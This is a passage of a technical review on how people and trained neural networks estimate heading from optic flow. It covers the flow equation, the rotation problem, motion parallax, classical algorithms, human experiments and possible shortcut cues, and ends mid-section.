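# What trained vision networks rely on when they estimate heading from optic flow

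## What does optic flow tell a moving observer about heading?

Heading is the direction in which an observer is moving at a given moment. As a person walks, or a car carries a camera along a road, nearby things move quickly across the image, distant things barely move, and the scene expands outward from a point ahead. Optic flow is this pattern of image motion, described by a velocity at each point in the image. The psychologist James Gibson argued in 1950 that people steer by it. Vision scientists have since studied how people estimate heading from flow, and engineers have written programs that do the same for robots. Both groups now also train artificial neural networks on the task. Even when these networks are accurate, they may rely on either the geometry of the flow or a simpler signal that correlates with heading in the training data. Distinguishing between these possibilities first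 requires understanding the geometry.

Self-motion at any instant combines translation, a change of position, and rotation, a turning of the eye, head or camera. Heading is the direction of translation alone. Li and Warren (2000), in *Perception of heading during rotation*, also separate heading from path. The two coincide on a straight path, but on a curved one the heading at each moment is the tangent to the path. Lappe, Bremmer and van den Berg (1999), in *Perception of self-motion*, use "optic flow" only for the pattern that body movement produces and call the total motion on a moving eye "retinal flow". Work on networks mostly uses "optic flow" for the total, because that is what a turning camera records.

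A trained network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image or a flow field as a list of numbers, which successive layers multiply and add, and the last layer yields a few outputs that the experimenter reads as heading. Layton and Steinmetz (2024) describe a typical case in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*. Each of their flow fields is a 15 × 15 grid of arrows covering a 90° view, which makes 450 numbers. Five outputs stand for the two angles of translation and the three components of rotation. The scenes are simulated. In half of them the observer moves relative to a single wall that squarely faces the camera at a depth between 2 and 32 m, and in the other half the observer moves above flat ground. The weights start out random. For each of 6,030 training fields, the computer compares the outputs with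 the true self-motion and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole set until the error on separate validation fields stops falling. A further 3,015 fields serve as the test. The error measure depends only on the network's answer, not on how the network arrives at it.

### The flow equation

Take a pinhole camera with focal length $f$. A scene point at depth $Z$ appears at image position $(x, y)$, with $x$ counted to the right. The observer translates with velocity $(T_x, T_y, T_z)$, where $T_z$ is the forward part, and turns with angular velocity $(R_x, R_y, R_z)$, that is, pitch, yaw and roll. If the scene is stationary, every point in it moves relative to the observer in a way that exactly reverses the observer's own motion. Projecting that relative velocity onto the image gives the equation that Longuet-Higgins and Prazdny published in 1980, and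 which Layton and Steinmetz use to generate their training data:

$$\dot{x} = \frac{xT_z - fT_x}{Z} + \frac{xy}{f}R_x - \left(f + \frac{x^2}{f}\right)R_y + yR_z$$

$$\dot{y} = \frac{yT_z - fT_y}{Z} + \left(f + \frac{y^2}{f}\right)R_x - \frac{xy}{f}R_y - xR_z$$

The fraction with $Z$ in the denominator is the translational part. It shrinks as depth grows, so a point at 8 m moves half as fast as a point at 4 m in the same image position. This difference in image velocity between depths is motion parallax. The remaining terms are the rotational part. They do not depend on $Z$, so when a camera turns, a lamp post and the mountain behind it shift together. Under a rightward yaw ($R_y > 0$), the whole image slides left at a speed of at least $fR_y$, and the $x^2$ term increases this speed away from the centre. At the edge of a 90° view, where $x = f$, the image moves twice as fast as in the middle.

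Optic flow depends on the observer's translation speed and the depth of the scene only through their ratio. If the observer's speed and all the distances double, the flow stays the same. Hildreth (1991) therefore notes in *Recovering Heading for Visually-Guided Navigation* that image motion alone cannot give absolute speed or absolute depth. It can give the direction of translation, so it makes sense to estimate heading from optic flow.

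### The focus of expansion, and what rotation does to it

Suppose first that the observer does not rotate. The rotational terms vanish, and the horizontal flow is zero where $xT_z = fT_x$. The same step for the vertical flow gives the second coordinate:

$$x_F = f\,\frac{T_x}{T_z}, \qquad y_F = f\,\frac{T_y}{T_z}$$

This point is the focus of expansion (FOE). It lies exactly in the direction of heading, because $T_x/T_z$ is the tangent of the horizontal heading angle. Putting it back into the flow equation shows why the flow looks radial:

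$$\dot{x} = \frac{T_z}{Z}(x - x_F), \qquad \dot{y} = \frac{T_z}{Z}(y - y_F)$$

Every arrow points directly away from the FOE, and depth affects only the arrow's length. The heading can therefore be found by extending two arrows backwards to where they cross, provided they do not lie on one line. This works even if the FOE is outside the picture. With real measurements the lines do not all meet at one point, and Burger and Bhanu (1990), in *Estimating 3-D Egomotion from Perspective Image Sequences*, show that noise in the arrows makes the FOE hard to locate precisely.

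Rotation spoils the method in a more basic way. Set $f = 1$, let the observer move forward at 1 m/s with a heading 10° to the right, so that $x_F = \tan 10° = 0.176$, and put a wall squarely in front of the camera at 4 m. Now add a rightward yaw of 0.05 rad/s, a little under 3° per second. Along the horizontal midline the flow is

$$\dot{x} = \frac{x - 0.176}{4} - 0.05\,(1 + x^2)$$

and it vanishes where $x^2 - 5x + 1.882 = 0$. The solution inside a normal field of view is $x = 0.410$, an angle of 22.3°. (The equation has a second root, at about 78°.) The flow around that point still expands, and it looks like the flow of someone heading 22° to the right. Move the wall back to 8 m, change nothing else, and the condition becomes $x^2 - 2.5x + 1.441 = 0$, with its nearer root at $x = 0.901$, or 42.0°. The observer's heading has been 10° throughout.

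The still point shifts in the direction of the turn because yaw moves the image left, and translational flow opposes that motion only to the right of the true FOE. The shift grows with depth because translational flow is weaker on a distant wall, so the two flows cancel further out. Past 8.4 m the two roots merge and disappear, and no point on the midline is still. Li and Warren describe both the shift and the disappearance of the focus, and the overall difficulty is known as the rotation problem. In *Heading perception depends on time-varying evolution of optic flow*, Burlingham and Heeger (2020) use an observer that takes the still point as its heading as their worst-case model.

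A wall is an especially bad scene for this. Near the centre of the image $x^2$ is small, and the yaw contributes almost the same leftward velocity everywhere. The horizontal flow is then approximately

$$\dot{x} \approx \frac{T_z}{Z}\left[x - \left(x_F + \frac{ZR_y}{T_z}\right)\right]$$

which is the flow of a pure translation towards a different place. For the wall at 4 m the bracket gives 0.376, or 20.6°, close to the exact 22.3°. Only the quadratic terms, which matter towards the edges of the image, distinguish a turning observer from a non-turning one with another heading. Lappe and colleagues make the same observation about the vertical wall: the two cases differ only in how speeds are distributed in the periphery, and people often confuse them.

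The human brain has signals from outside the image about the movements of the eyes and head, and could use them to remove the rotational part of the flow. A network whose only input is flow lacks these signals, so if it removes rotation at all, it must do so from the flow itself.

### Cancelling rotation with motion parallax

The way out follows from the absence of $Z$ in the rotational terms. Take two points at the same image position but at depths $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, as when a fence post stands in front of a house. Their rotational velocities are identical. Subtract one flow from the other and rotation drops out completely:

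$$\Delta\dot{x} = T_z\left(\frac{1}{Z_1} - \frac{1}{Z_2}\right)(x - x_F), \qquad \Delta\dot{y} = T_z\left(\frac{1}{Z_1} - \frac{1}{Z_2}\right)(y - y_F)$$

The difference vector lies on the line that joins the image position to the true FOE. The two depths affect the vector's length but not which line it lies on. At the FOE, the difference is zero whatever the depths, so Li and Warren describe heading in a dense scene as the point of zero parallax, the one place where near and far objects have the same image motion.

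The observer of the previous example can serve again, with 10° heading and the same yaw, but now with points at 4 m and at 8 m both visible at two image positions. The flow equation gives these velocities, in radians per second or very nearly so:

| Image position | Flow at 4 m | Flow at 8 m | Near minus far |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.4) | (−0.002, 0.092) | (−0.030, 0.042) | (0.028, 0.050) |
| (−0.2, 0.4) | (−0.146, 0.104) | (−0.099, 0.054) | (−0.047, 0.050) |

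The difference vectors point away from the heading, although none of the four raw arrows does. The difference vector at (0.4, 0.4) defines a line with slope 0.050/0.028, about 1.79. The heading could be anywhere on this line, so a second pair is needed. The difference vector at (−0.2, 0.4) defines a line with slope about −1.06, and the two lines cross at $x = 0.176$, $y = 0$. The heading is the arctangent of 0.176, which is 10°. The calculation did not need the depths, the speed or the rate of turn.

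A single flow field does not determine the observer's path. The same field arises whether the observer travels in a straight line while turning the camera or moves on a circle with gaze fixed relative to the direction of travel. Li and Warren give the radius of that circle as speed divided by rotation rate, which is about 20 m in the example. The momentary heading, which the networks are trained to estimate, is the same in both cases.

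### How classical methods solve for heading

Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for estimating heading from a flow field before anyone trained networks to do it. Most of these methods measure differences between neighbouring flow vectors, compare the field with stored patterns, or search for the translation that best fits the whole field.

Differential parallax turns the derivation above into a procedure. The derivation needs two depths at exactly one image position, which real images seldom supply. Rieger and Lawton relaxed this requirement in 1985. In Hildreth's description, their algorithm takes the velocity differences between each point and its neighbours, finds their dominant orientation, and keeps the result only where the differences line up strongly, which tends to happen at depth edges. It then estimates the FOE as the best common intersection of the lines along the remaining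 orientations. Once the FOE is known, any motion perpendicular to the lines through it must come from rotation, so the algorithm can recover the rotation and then the relative depths.

The relaxation introduces error. In the worked example, if the far point of the first pair is moved 0.05 to the right, a separation of about 2.3°, the line through the near point crosses the midline at 12.0° instead of 10°, partly because the rotational velocities at the two positions no longer quite cancel. Sparse flow makes such wide pairings necessary. Little depth variation is a bigger problem because it shortens the difference vectors, so the same measurement error tilts their lines more. A sideways error of 0.003 rad/s in the first difference vector tilts its line by 3° when the depths are 4 and 8 m, but by 20° when they are 7 and 8 m. A single frontal wall has no depth differences.

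Template matching uses the whole flow field at once. In Perrone's 1992 model, units tuned to local speed and direction feed larger detectors, each wired to respond to the flow that one particular heading would produce, and the most active detector indicates the heading. Pooling over many arrows averages out noise. Rotation makes matching harder because each heading can occur with any rate of turn and any scene layout, which multiplies the number of possible flow fields. Li and Warren class Perrone's model with those that first estimate rotation from distant points and then subtract it. This can work because translation barely moves distant points in the image: for a point at 100 m and $x = 0.4$ in the running example, the translational velocity is only 0.002, against −0.058 from the yaw. Indoors, or in front of the wall at 4 m, no point is far enough away for this. A detector for pure translation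 towards 21° will also fit the central part of the wall's flow almost perfectly, although the heading is 10°.

Heading can be estimated without knowing rotation or depth beforehand, by searching for the translation that best fits the flow. The abstract of *Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Motion* reports that an exact algebraic step splits the flow equation and leaves a relation between image velocities and translation alone. In *Linear Subspace Methods for Recovering Translational Direction*, Jepson and Heeger solve the resulting equations in sequence, first for translation, then rotation, then relative depth. If a candidate heading is correct, translation moves each image point only along the line joining it to the candidate FOE, so any motion perpendicular to those lines must come from rotation. This perpendicular motion does not depend on depth, so the three components of rotation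 must explain it at every point in the field. If the candidate is wrong, they generally cannot explain all of it. The method measures the unexplained motion for each candidate and chooses the heading that leaves the least.

Solving for heading requires at least as many velocity measurements as unknowns. $N$ points give $2N$ velocity components, and there are $N + 5$ unknowns: one depth per point, three rotation rates and two heading angles. The two counts are equal at five points. Lappe and colleagues require more than six points for a solution, and many more help when measurements are noisy.

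A narrow view makes this search harder. In a field only 10° wide, $x$ never exceeds 0.087, so the quadratic part of the yaw flow is below 1% of the uniform part. If the scene is a wall, the residues are then almost equally small for a turning observer heading 10° right and a non-turning observer heading further right. Depth variation makes the two cases distinguishable, because no single shift of the FOE can match a rotation at two depths at once. However, *Comparison of Approaches to Egomotion Computation* (Tian, Tomasi and Heeger, 1996) tested the common belief that a larger field of view gives better estimates and found that it does not necessarily do so.

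Foulkes, Rushton and Warren (2013), in *Heading recovery from optic flow*, ran implementations of all three ideas on the same displays: clouds of 5 to 200 dots, seen in pure forward translation, with the direction of each dot either exact or perturbed by random noise of up to 15° standard deviation. The pair-differencing method coped worst. It kept improving as dots were added to clean flow, since more dots meant closer pairs, but it could not tolerate the noise. Perrone's templates and the search method both did well on clean flow even with very few dots. Under noise the search method's thresholds rose far above those of people, and the templates came closer to human levels. There was no rotation in these displays, so the ranking says nothing about how the methods compare on the problem that parallax solves. It does show that the method with the neatest derivation can be the most fragile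 one in use. (Foulkes and colleagues did modify it, so that it used the closest available pairs and did not pool over many of them, and they note that pooling could help.)

### When a property of the flow counts as an invariant

A flow invariant is a property of the flow that specifies heading regardless of the scene's layout, within stated conditions. If changing the depths in the scene changes the heading that a property indicates, the property is not invariant. The still point in a rotating observer's flow fails this test because moving the wall from 4 to 8 m shifted that point from 22° to 42°. Averages over the whole field generally fail too, because nearer surfaces affect them more.

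The focus of expansion (FOE) marks the heading of an observer who moves forward without rotating through a stationary scene. It does so however the scene is arranged, because rearranging the scene changes the lengths of the arrows but not their directions. If the observer moves backward, the arrows converge on a point opposite to the heading. If the observer moves purely sideways, $T_z$ is zero, so the arrows are parallel and have no focus at any finite point in the image.

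Parallax also works when the observer is rotating, in principle at any rate of turn. It requires some translation, depth differences at two or more image positions that do not lie on one line through the FOE, and velocity measurements accurate enough for the differences to be detectable above the noise. The scene must again be stationary. A pedestrian in front of a building also produces a difference vector, but its direction depends on the pedestrian's own movement. To handle moving objects, Hildreth's extension of Rieger and Lawton's algorithm divides the image into overlapping circular patches and counts how many of the lines along the difference vectors pass through each one. Lines from the stationary scene converge on the patch containing the FOE, so the algorithm can identify that patch and discard stray lines, provided moving objects do not fill too much of the view.

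Burlingham and Heeger propose a cue related to parallax that compares flow at different moments instead of different depths. If the rotation and the heading stay constant relative to the camera, the rotational flow at a given image position stays constant too. Only the translational flow changes, as the depth at that position changes, so the acceleration of the flow radiates from the true heading, as the parallax vectors do. On their two-wall displays, with walls at 12.5 and 25 m, ordinary parallax in a single flow field was enough for an unbiased estimate, but the people they tested were biased when they had only that one flow field.

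These conditions apply to training data as well as to real streets. Half of Layton and Steinmetz's scenes consist of one frontal wall, so no image position in them ever shows two depths. A network therefore cannot use the difference between near and far points to estimate heading from those flow fields.

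## What do people rely on when they judge heading from flow?

Researchers often use human judgements as the standard for heading networks. Vision scientists agree fairly well on how accurate people are when they move forward without turning, but they disagree about how people cope with rotation. People might use parallax, or the way the flow changes over time, to remove the effect of rotation from the flow, though a recent proposal holds that they never remove it.

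### Accuracy without rotation

People often judge their heading to within 1° when they move nearly straight ahead, but their error can reach 10° or more when the heading is far to the side. Layton, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite both figures from earlier experiments in *The Accuracy of 3D Heading Perception*, and also tested which way the errors go. Their observers wore a virtual-reality headset and saw simulated straight-line motion in all directions, including upward, downward and backward. When the motion stopped, they used a handheld controller to point a virtual laser beam in the direction they thought they had moved. They pointed too close to the line running straight ahead and behind, and too close to the horizontal.

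Earlier studies of horizontal headings, in which observers responded by turning a dial, had found the reverse, an error toward the side. Layton and colleagues therefore tried both methods on horizontal headings and found a bias toward the centre when people pointed and toward the periphery when they used the dial. Their report is a conference abstract that gives neither the number of observers nor the size of either bias. Still, if the sign of the error depends on the response method, part of the error must come from the response. A network neither points nor turns a dial, so anyone who reports that it shares the human centre bias has to specify which human response they mean.

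People also show a centre bias on an ordinary monitor. Warren and Saunders (1995), in *Perceiving heading in the presence of moving objects*, simulated motion toward a wall of dots and asked participants whether their heading lay left or right of a vertical line. The average error was about 1.5° toward the middle of the screen, which they attributed to missing flow beyond the screen's edge. They excluded a third of their recruits (4 of 12 in one experiment, 6 of 18 in the next) for being unable to do the basic task reliably, so their figures describe only people who could.

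### Rotation without an eye movement

The standard test of whether people can remove rotation using flow alone compares two conditions that produce the same flow on the retina but different eye-movement signals. In the "actual rotation" condition, the screen shows the flow of pure translation while a fixation point slides sideways. The observer's eye follows the point, and its turning adds the rotational flow. In the "simulated rotation" condition, the fixation point stays still and the screen shows translational and rotational flow already added together, so the commands to the eye muscles indicate that the eye is not turning. If people judge heading equally well in both conditions, flow is enough to remove the rotation.

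Li and Warren describe conflicting early results. For scenes with depth, Warren and Hannon found thresholds below 1.5° with both real and simulated eye movements, at average turning rates under 1°/s. Royden, Banks and Crowell tested rates up to 5°/s and found errors of up to 15° with simulated eye movements, while judgements with real eye movements stayed accurate. Ordinary walking can produce a rate of 5°/s, for example when the walker fixates the ground 4 m ahead.

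Li and Warren suspected that the displays explained earlier results. Most experiments had used sparse dots, which supply few near and far points close together in the image, and therefore little usable parallax. They simulated 1.5 seconds of fast walking at 2 m/s over flat ground, with average turning rates of up to 7°/s, and asked observers to place a line 10 m away on their future path. When the ground consisted of 700 dots, errors in the simulated condition reached 15°. They stayed below 4° on densely textured ground, and below 2° when the scene also contained wide upright slabs. The experiment had 38 observers, but differences in observers and screen size confound the comparison. Eight people in Berkeley saw the simulated dot display on a screen 69° wide, while groups of 13 at Brown University saw the textured scenes on a screen 112° wide.

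The follow-up experiments avoid that problem and rule out some simpler strategies. Thirteen observers saw texture on only part of the ground. When the texture covered a band between 1.4 and 3.5 m away, where the expansion is strongest, errors came close to 15° at 5°/s, compared with less than 4° for the full ground. People were therefore not relying only on the expansion near their feet. In the next experiment, nine observers, three of whom had taken part in both earlier ones, saw 231 textured posts within a depth of 18 m, slightly less than the depth of the dot display. Their errors were again less than 4° at 5°/s, which is hard to explain if people estimate the rotation from distant points. Removing the posts from a 10° wedge around the heading made no difference, so observers did not need to see the point of zero parallax.

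The last experiment kept the ground flow, including all its parallax, the same and changed only whether a post carried the fixation point. Six observers saw the post standing on the textured ground, and their errors stayed below 6° at 5°/s. Errors rose to about 16° when ten observers, including four of the first six, saw the fixation point floating without a post.

The observers in this last experiment were judging their path, and a single flow field does not determine whether a path is straight or curved, so the result need not count against parallax. An observer could recover the momentary heading perfectly and still mistake the rotation for a bend in the path. At 2 m/s and a steady 5°/s, the bend would have a radius of 22.9 m, and a point 10 m away on it would lie $\arcsin(10/45.8)$, or 12.6°, to the side of the momentary heading. Most of the 16° error could therefore arise with no error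 in heading. Li and Warren interpret the result this way. They propose that people get the heading from parallax and use an object fixed in the scene to track how that heading moves. On this reading the evidence for parallax is good but indirect, because nobody in these experiments reported the momentary heading, which the networks learn to output.

### One flow field or a changing one?

In all these displays, the flow field changed as the simulated observer moved. Burlingham and Heeger wanted to know what people could do with a single flow field, shown long enough to be seen well. Two frames would show a single flow field, but too briefly. Replacing each dot after a short time does not keep the flow field from changing, because the overall pattern still follows the observer's movement.

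The experimenters first computed the flow for a person walking at 1.5 m/s on a circular path in front of two walls. They then covered the screen with stationary windows, 0.3° across, each containing crossed stripes. In the first version, the stripes in each window drifted at the flow's velocity at that location and kept that velocity for the full four seconds. Observers saw motion everywhere, but the windows stayed still and the flow field never changed. In the second version, the windows stayed still while the stripes sped up or slowed down as the flow at that location would on a real walk. In the third, the windows moved across the screen as ordinary dots do. Observers judged whether they were heading left or right of the centre and learned after each trial whether they were correct.

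The results, pooled over ten observers, were as follows.

| Rate of turn | One constant flow field | Evolving flow, fixed windows | Moving windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8°/s | 1.6° | 0.15° | 0.3° |
| 2°/s | 5.2° | 1.6° | 1.9° |

The errors were biased in the direction of the turn. Feedback did not eliminate them, and neither did doubling the number of windows for three of the observers. Only five people saw the evolving flow in fixed windows, and only four saw the moving windows. However, the same five also saw the constant field before and after the evolving flow, so the improvement is not just a difference between people or an effect of practice.

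With the last flow field of the sequence, people's average answer fell about halfway between their true heading and the still point in the flow. Four observers' answers came close to the still point at some rates of turn. People therefore seem to remove part of the effect of rotation when they judge heading from one flow field, and the amount varies from person to person.

Burlingham and Heeger also removed parallax by showing a single wall to three observers, including Burlingham. Evolving flow reduced the bias in all three, and for two of them the bias at a rightward 2°/s was indistinguishable from zero. This is the strongest support for their proposal that people use the acceleration of the flow, because a method that needs two depths at once cannot work with a single wall.

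Li and Warren thought people could not see acceleration well enough to judge heading from it. They cited measurements in which people noticed a change in speed only when it reached 50% to 100%. Burlingham and Heeger cite a threshold of 5% for drifting stripes, and add that thresholds for moving dots are five to ten times higher. Their own stimulus used drifting stripes, so it may have made acceleration seem more useful than it usually is, although accuracy was nearly the same with the travelling windows, which resemble dots.

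The two experiments are compatible. In Li and Warren's experiment, the walker moved parallel to the textured ground and the view turned only sideways, so the depth of the ground at each image position never changed. Burlingham and Heeger identify this as the one kind of scene in which their cue vanishes. The rate of turn also rose during each trial, which would mislead an observer who relied on acceleration. Yet with a single post in the scene, people's errors stayed within a few degrees, so something other than acceleration must have helped them.

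Conversely, the constant flow field did contain parallax, but it was shown through about 168 small windows per wall on a screen 40° wide. Yaw flow is only 13% faster at the edge of such a screen than in the middle, but more than three times as fast at the edge of a 112° screen. The wide, dense displays made rotation much easier to recognise. People may well use parallax when there is plenty of it and changes in the flow over time when there is not, but no experiment here varied both parallax and change over time for the same observers with a wide view.

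Time also affects heading judgements when there is no rotation. Ali, Decker and Layton (2023), in *Temporal stability of human heading perception*, showed twelve students 750 ms of motion along one heading, then 250 or 500 ms along a heading 3°, 6° or 12° away. To isolate the effect of the switch, they subtracted each person's error on trials that contained only the final heading. Judgements were biased toward the earlier heading. The bias was larger when the switch was larger or the new heading was shown for less time, and a blackout late in the trial increased it.

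A network like Layton and Steinmetz's takes one flow field at a time and keeps nothing from the previous one, so it cannot reproduce this pull or benefit from changes in the flow over time. If such a network solves rotation perfectly from a single field, it does better than people did with one constant field, and its success is weak evidence of how people solve the problem.

### Steering by retinal curl

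Zorpala and López-Moliner (2026), in *Beyond the Focus of Expansion*, argue that people do not need to recover the FOE in the first place. Curl measures how strongly a flow field turns around a point. Imagine a walker who keeps looking at a spot on the ground to the left of the path. Because the eye follows the spot, it stays still on the retina. Ground nearer than the spot slides to the left of it, and ground beyond it slides to the right. Near ground is lower in the image, so the flow around the spot turns clockwise. It turns the other way if the spot is to the right of the path, and if the walker heads straight for the spot there is no turning. For flat ground they give

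$$\text{curl} = \frac{v \sin\psi \cos\alpha}{h}$$

where $v$ is walking speed, $h$ is eye height, $\psi$ is the horizontal angle between gaze and heading, and $\alpha$ is the downward angle of gaze. The cue is a relative of parallax, since it exists only because near and far ground move differently. But it works without any separation of translation from rotation.

Twelve seated observers watched simulated walks of 11 to 12 seconds over textured ground. They kept their eyes on a dot that began 20 m ahead and up to 4 m to one side, and turned a small wheel to show where they were heading. On straight paths, the heading they reported drifted away from the dot, to the right if they looked left and vice versa. Rotating the image around the dot at the rate that cancelled the expected curl nearly eliminated this error, and rotating it at twice that rate reversed the error's direction. Adding rotation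 also produced an error when the dot was straight ahead, where there is no natural curl.

This manipulation is more informative than the correlation would be. Turning the picture around the line of sight produces nearly the same flow as a roll of the eye, and that flow does not depend on depth. Someone who used parallax to remove all rotation should give the same answer with or without the added rotation, but these observers gave different answers.

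In a review published with the paper, an *eLife* reviewer objected that curl gives heading only relative to the point a person is looking at. People look somewhere new every few hundred milliseconds, and the curl changes each time although the heading does not. The model that Zorpala and López-Moliner fitted to the judgements also had to start from a known heading. The reviewer also pointed out that the amount of curl depends on more than heading. According to the formula, if eye height and gaze pitch are equal, a person who walks at 1 m/s and looks 11.3° to the side gets the same curl as one who walks at 2 m/s and looks 5.6° to the side. A walker can therefore tell from curl alone which way to turn to reach the fixated spot, but not how far to turn.

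In the revision, Zorpala and López-Moliner added the formula, accepted that curl does not map one-to-one onto heading, and argued that people can scale curl using what they know of their gaze, speed and eye height. They also stated explicitly that the observers reported heading relative to the scene, and made weaker claims for a version of the model with only two adjustable numbers, which did not match the straight-path judgements of several observers.

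The reviewer was still concerned that the error's delay of three to five seconds in building up might come from the experimenters' calculation, which averaged the curl over 2.4 seconds. The experimenters replied that the averaging was part of the model, not the responses. This seems right, because the delay also appears on trials with unaltered flow, where there was no cancelling signal to average.

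This error is in the opposite direction to the one in simulated rotation, where people misjudge heading toward the turn, and so toward the point they are fixating. Li and Warren had found a small error away from fixation when observers actually moved their eyes over textured scenes, but two people accounted for most of it and it did not recur. In a conference abstract, *Eye movements Affect Heading Perception from Optic Flow* (2025), Anderson, Cooper and Otero-Millan report that accuracy fell as people looked further to the side of the FOE, while the speed and direction of pursuit mattered little. They model this with prior expectations and with noise in the visual signals and the signals about eye position and movement. Curl also increases as gaze moves sideways, so either account could explain their result. The trials with the dot straight ahead favour curl, because the error appeared in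 those trials without any sideways gaze.

We can reasonably conclude that curl influences what people report during a long, steady fixation on the ground, but not that they get their momentary heading from it. The experimenters analysed the error mostly as a drift of the reported path in metres, so it is hard to compare with the angles in the other studies.

### An object in front of the heading point

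Most methods in the previous section assumed a stationary scene, but people often walk and drive among things that move. Warren and Saunders simulated translation toward a wall of 300 dots on a screen 40° wide. A square patch, 10° across in the main conditions, approached on its own course in front of the wall. Its dots expanded from a focus 6° to one side of the true heading. Someone who averaged all the motion would report a heading between that focus and the true one.

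The object had no effect on the eight observers in the first experiment when it was well away from the heading point. When it covered the heading point, it pulled twelve observers' judgements toward its own focus, by 2.3° when the wall's dots showed through it and 3.7° when it hid them. A third experiment, again with twelve observers, mixed the two placements at random, and the corresponding biases were 1.6° and 3.1°. A plain black square that hid the same part of the wall but had no moving dots produced no reliable bias, so the error came from the object's motion and not from the loss of the FOE.

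Two of the observers were also tested on whether they could see the moving object, and they saw it on 97% of trials when it was see-through and on every trial when it was opaque. Apparently people can see that something is moving on its own and still let it affect their heading estimate. Warren and Saunders conclude that people pool motion over a wide area and give most weight to the part near the heading point.

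Warren and Saunders also count the see-through condition against Hildreth's parallax method, since it contained the most relative motion and people still erred. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the wall had only one depth, so a parallax method could use only the differences between the wall's flow and the object's, which give the wrong heading. At the start of a trial the wall expanded at a rate of 0.2 per second and the object at 0.3. Subtracting one flow from the other gives vectors that radiate from a point nearly 18° from the heading, three times as far from it as the object's focus is. People erred by only 2° to 4°, so they were not relying on parallax in this scene, but they might in a scene with more depth. Warren and Saunders suggest testing such a background.

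The kind of object motion also matters. Royden and Hildreth used a very similar method, but their object moved mainly sideways and hardly expanded. They found a bias in the direction the object moved, while the bias here went the opposite way. A network has to reproduce both errors before we can say that it treats moving objects as people do.

### Static patterns that point elsewhere

The judgements so far could all in principle come from motion alone, but people also use static shape. When something moves fast, the eye blurs it into a streak, and on a straight course the streaks point back to the FOE. Niehorster, Cheng and Li (2010), in *Optimal combination of form and motion cues in human heading perception*, separated shape from motion by showing people a cloud of 100 pairs of dots for one second. Each pair moved away from one point, the motion FOE, while the line through its two dots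 pointed to the form FOE. On some trials the two points coincided, and on the rest the form FOE was 5° or 10° to the side. The pairs rotated slightly as they moved to keep pointing to the form FOE, but too little for most viewers to notice.

Eight observers marked their heading with a mouse. Their answers shifted 0.78° toward the form FOE for every degree of conflict, but only 0.27° per degree when a stationary pattern of pairs lay over a separate cloud of moving dots. Twelve observers then saw the moving pairs with some of them turned at random. The shift shrank as fewer pairs followed the pattern, but it was still present when only a quarter did.

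Part of this effect arises before anyone reads the pattern as a whole, because a slanted pair of dots appears to move partly along its slant. To measure that part, Niehorster and colleagues showed six observers single dots whose directions they had bent in the same way, with no visible pairs. This produced about half of the full bias. They attributed the rest to a combination of two estimates, the form FOE and the already shifted motion FOE, each weighted by its reliability:

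$$H = w_f F_f + (1 - w_f)F_m, \qquad w_f = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_m^2}$$

$H$ is the perceived heading, $F_f$ and $F_m$ are the perceived form and motion foci, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of a person's answers when only form or only motion is available. In a pilot test, the standard deviations were about 2.0° for form and 2.45° for motion, which makes $w_f$ about 0.60. With the form FOE at 10° and the motion FOE shifted to about 3.9°, the formula gives 7.6°, close to the observed 7.8°. The formal predictions for six observers also matched the data from the earlier groups. The groups were small and had few people in common, so the match supports the weighting rule but doesn't rule out similar ones.

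A network can make this error if it receives images, but not if it receives only flow vectors, because the vectors don't encode which way a pair of dots was slanted.

### Human results to test a network against

These results are specific enough for a direct comparison, provided that the network gets the same display and an input that contains the cue:

- Without rotation, errors grow from about 1° near straight ahead to 10° or more for headings far to the side. The direction of the bias depends on how people respond.
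- Under simulated rotation, answers lean toward the turn. Sparse dots give path errors of up to 15°, and dense texture with a fixed object keeps them to a few degrees.
- At 2°/s, the heading error falls from 5.2° to 1.6° when the flow evolves instead of staying constant. This test needs a network that takes a sequence.
- An approaching object over the heading point shifts the answer by roughly 2° to 4° toward its own focus. The same object elsewhere does not, and neither does a black one.
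- Moving dot pairs that point 10° to the side of the motion FOE shift the answer by nearly 8°. This test needs images.
- After a sudden change of heading, the answer stays partly with the old one, and more so after a short view of the new one.
- During a long fixation on the ground, added curl shifts the reported heading. A network would need the direction of gaze as well as the flow, and the meaning of the human result is still in dispute.

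## Which simpler cues could a network use, and which stimuli expose them?

Many rules can produce the correct headings from the same flow fields, so a low error does not show which rule a network has learned. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) sort such rules by how well they carry over to new data. Some fit only the training examples. Others, called shortcuts, also work on new examples from the same source but fail when the conditions change. A few, including the rule the designers wanted, keep working when the examples change in ways that should make no difference.

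In their toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the answer, because it had learned to use location. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller, as would recognising the shapes, which is what people do. Nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over location or pixel count.

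A shortcut cue is a signal that predicts heading in the training data but does not specify it in general. Whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the conditions in which it has to work. If a camera slides along a rail without turning, the focus of expansion (FOE) is enough to find its heading. If the camera turns, a network that still takes the motionless point in the flow as its heading is using a shortcut. The retinal curl described in *Beyond the Focus of Expansion* is enough for steering toward a spot that the walker is looking at, but not for reporting heading as an angle.

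Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that the usual training procedure is biased toward simple functions, and that a common error measure for classification makes a network more likely to stop learning once it has found one good predictor. More data from the same source seldom helps, because it contains the same accidental regularity. The design of the network can help. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter everywhere in the image, could not have learned the star-and-moon shortcut. Heading networks can't have this protection. They have to use location, because a leftward arrow at the left edge of the view means something different from one at the right edge.

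### Cues in the motion

The simplest cue a network could use is the average of all the flow arrows. In front of a wall, the average arrow points opposite to the sideways part of the observer's movement, so an observer who heads to the right sees the image drift left on average. *STSBench* (2026) presents a dataset of recordings from the dorsal stream, the part of the primate visual cortex that includes the motion areas. A linear regression fitted to the neurons' activity predicted each video's average direction of motion. On new videos, the predicted and actual directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.923, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.051 when the directions were shuffled.

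But the average flow direction indicates only whether the heading is to the left or right, not how far. At the same forward speed, a heading 10° to the right in front of a wall at 4 m produces the same average flow vector as a heading 19.4° to the right in front of a wall at 8 m. A yaw to the right also produces a leftward average, even without sideways movement.

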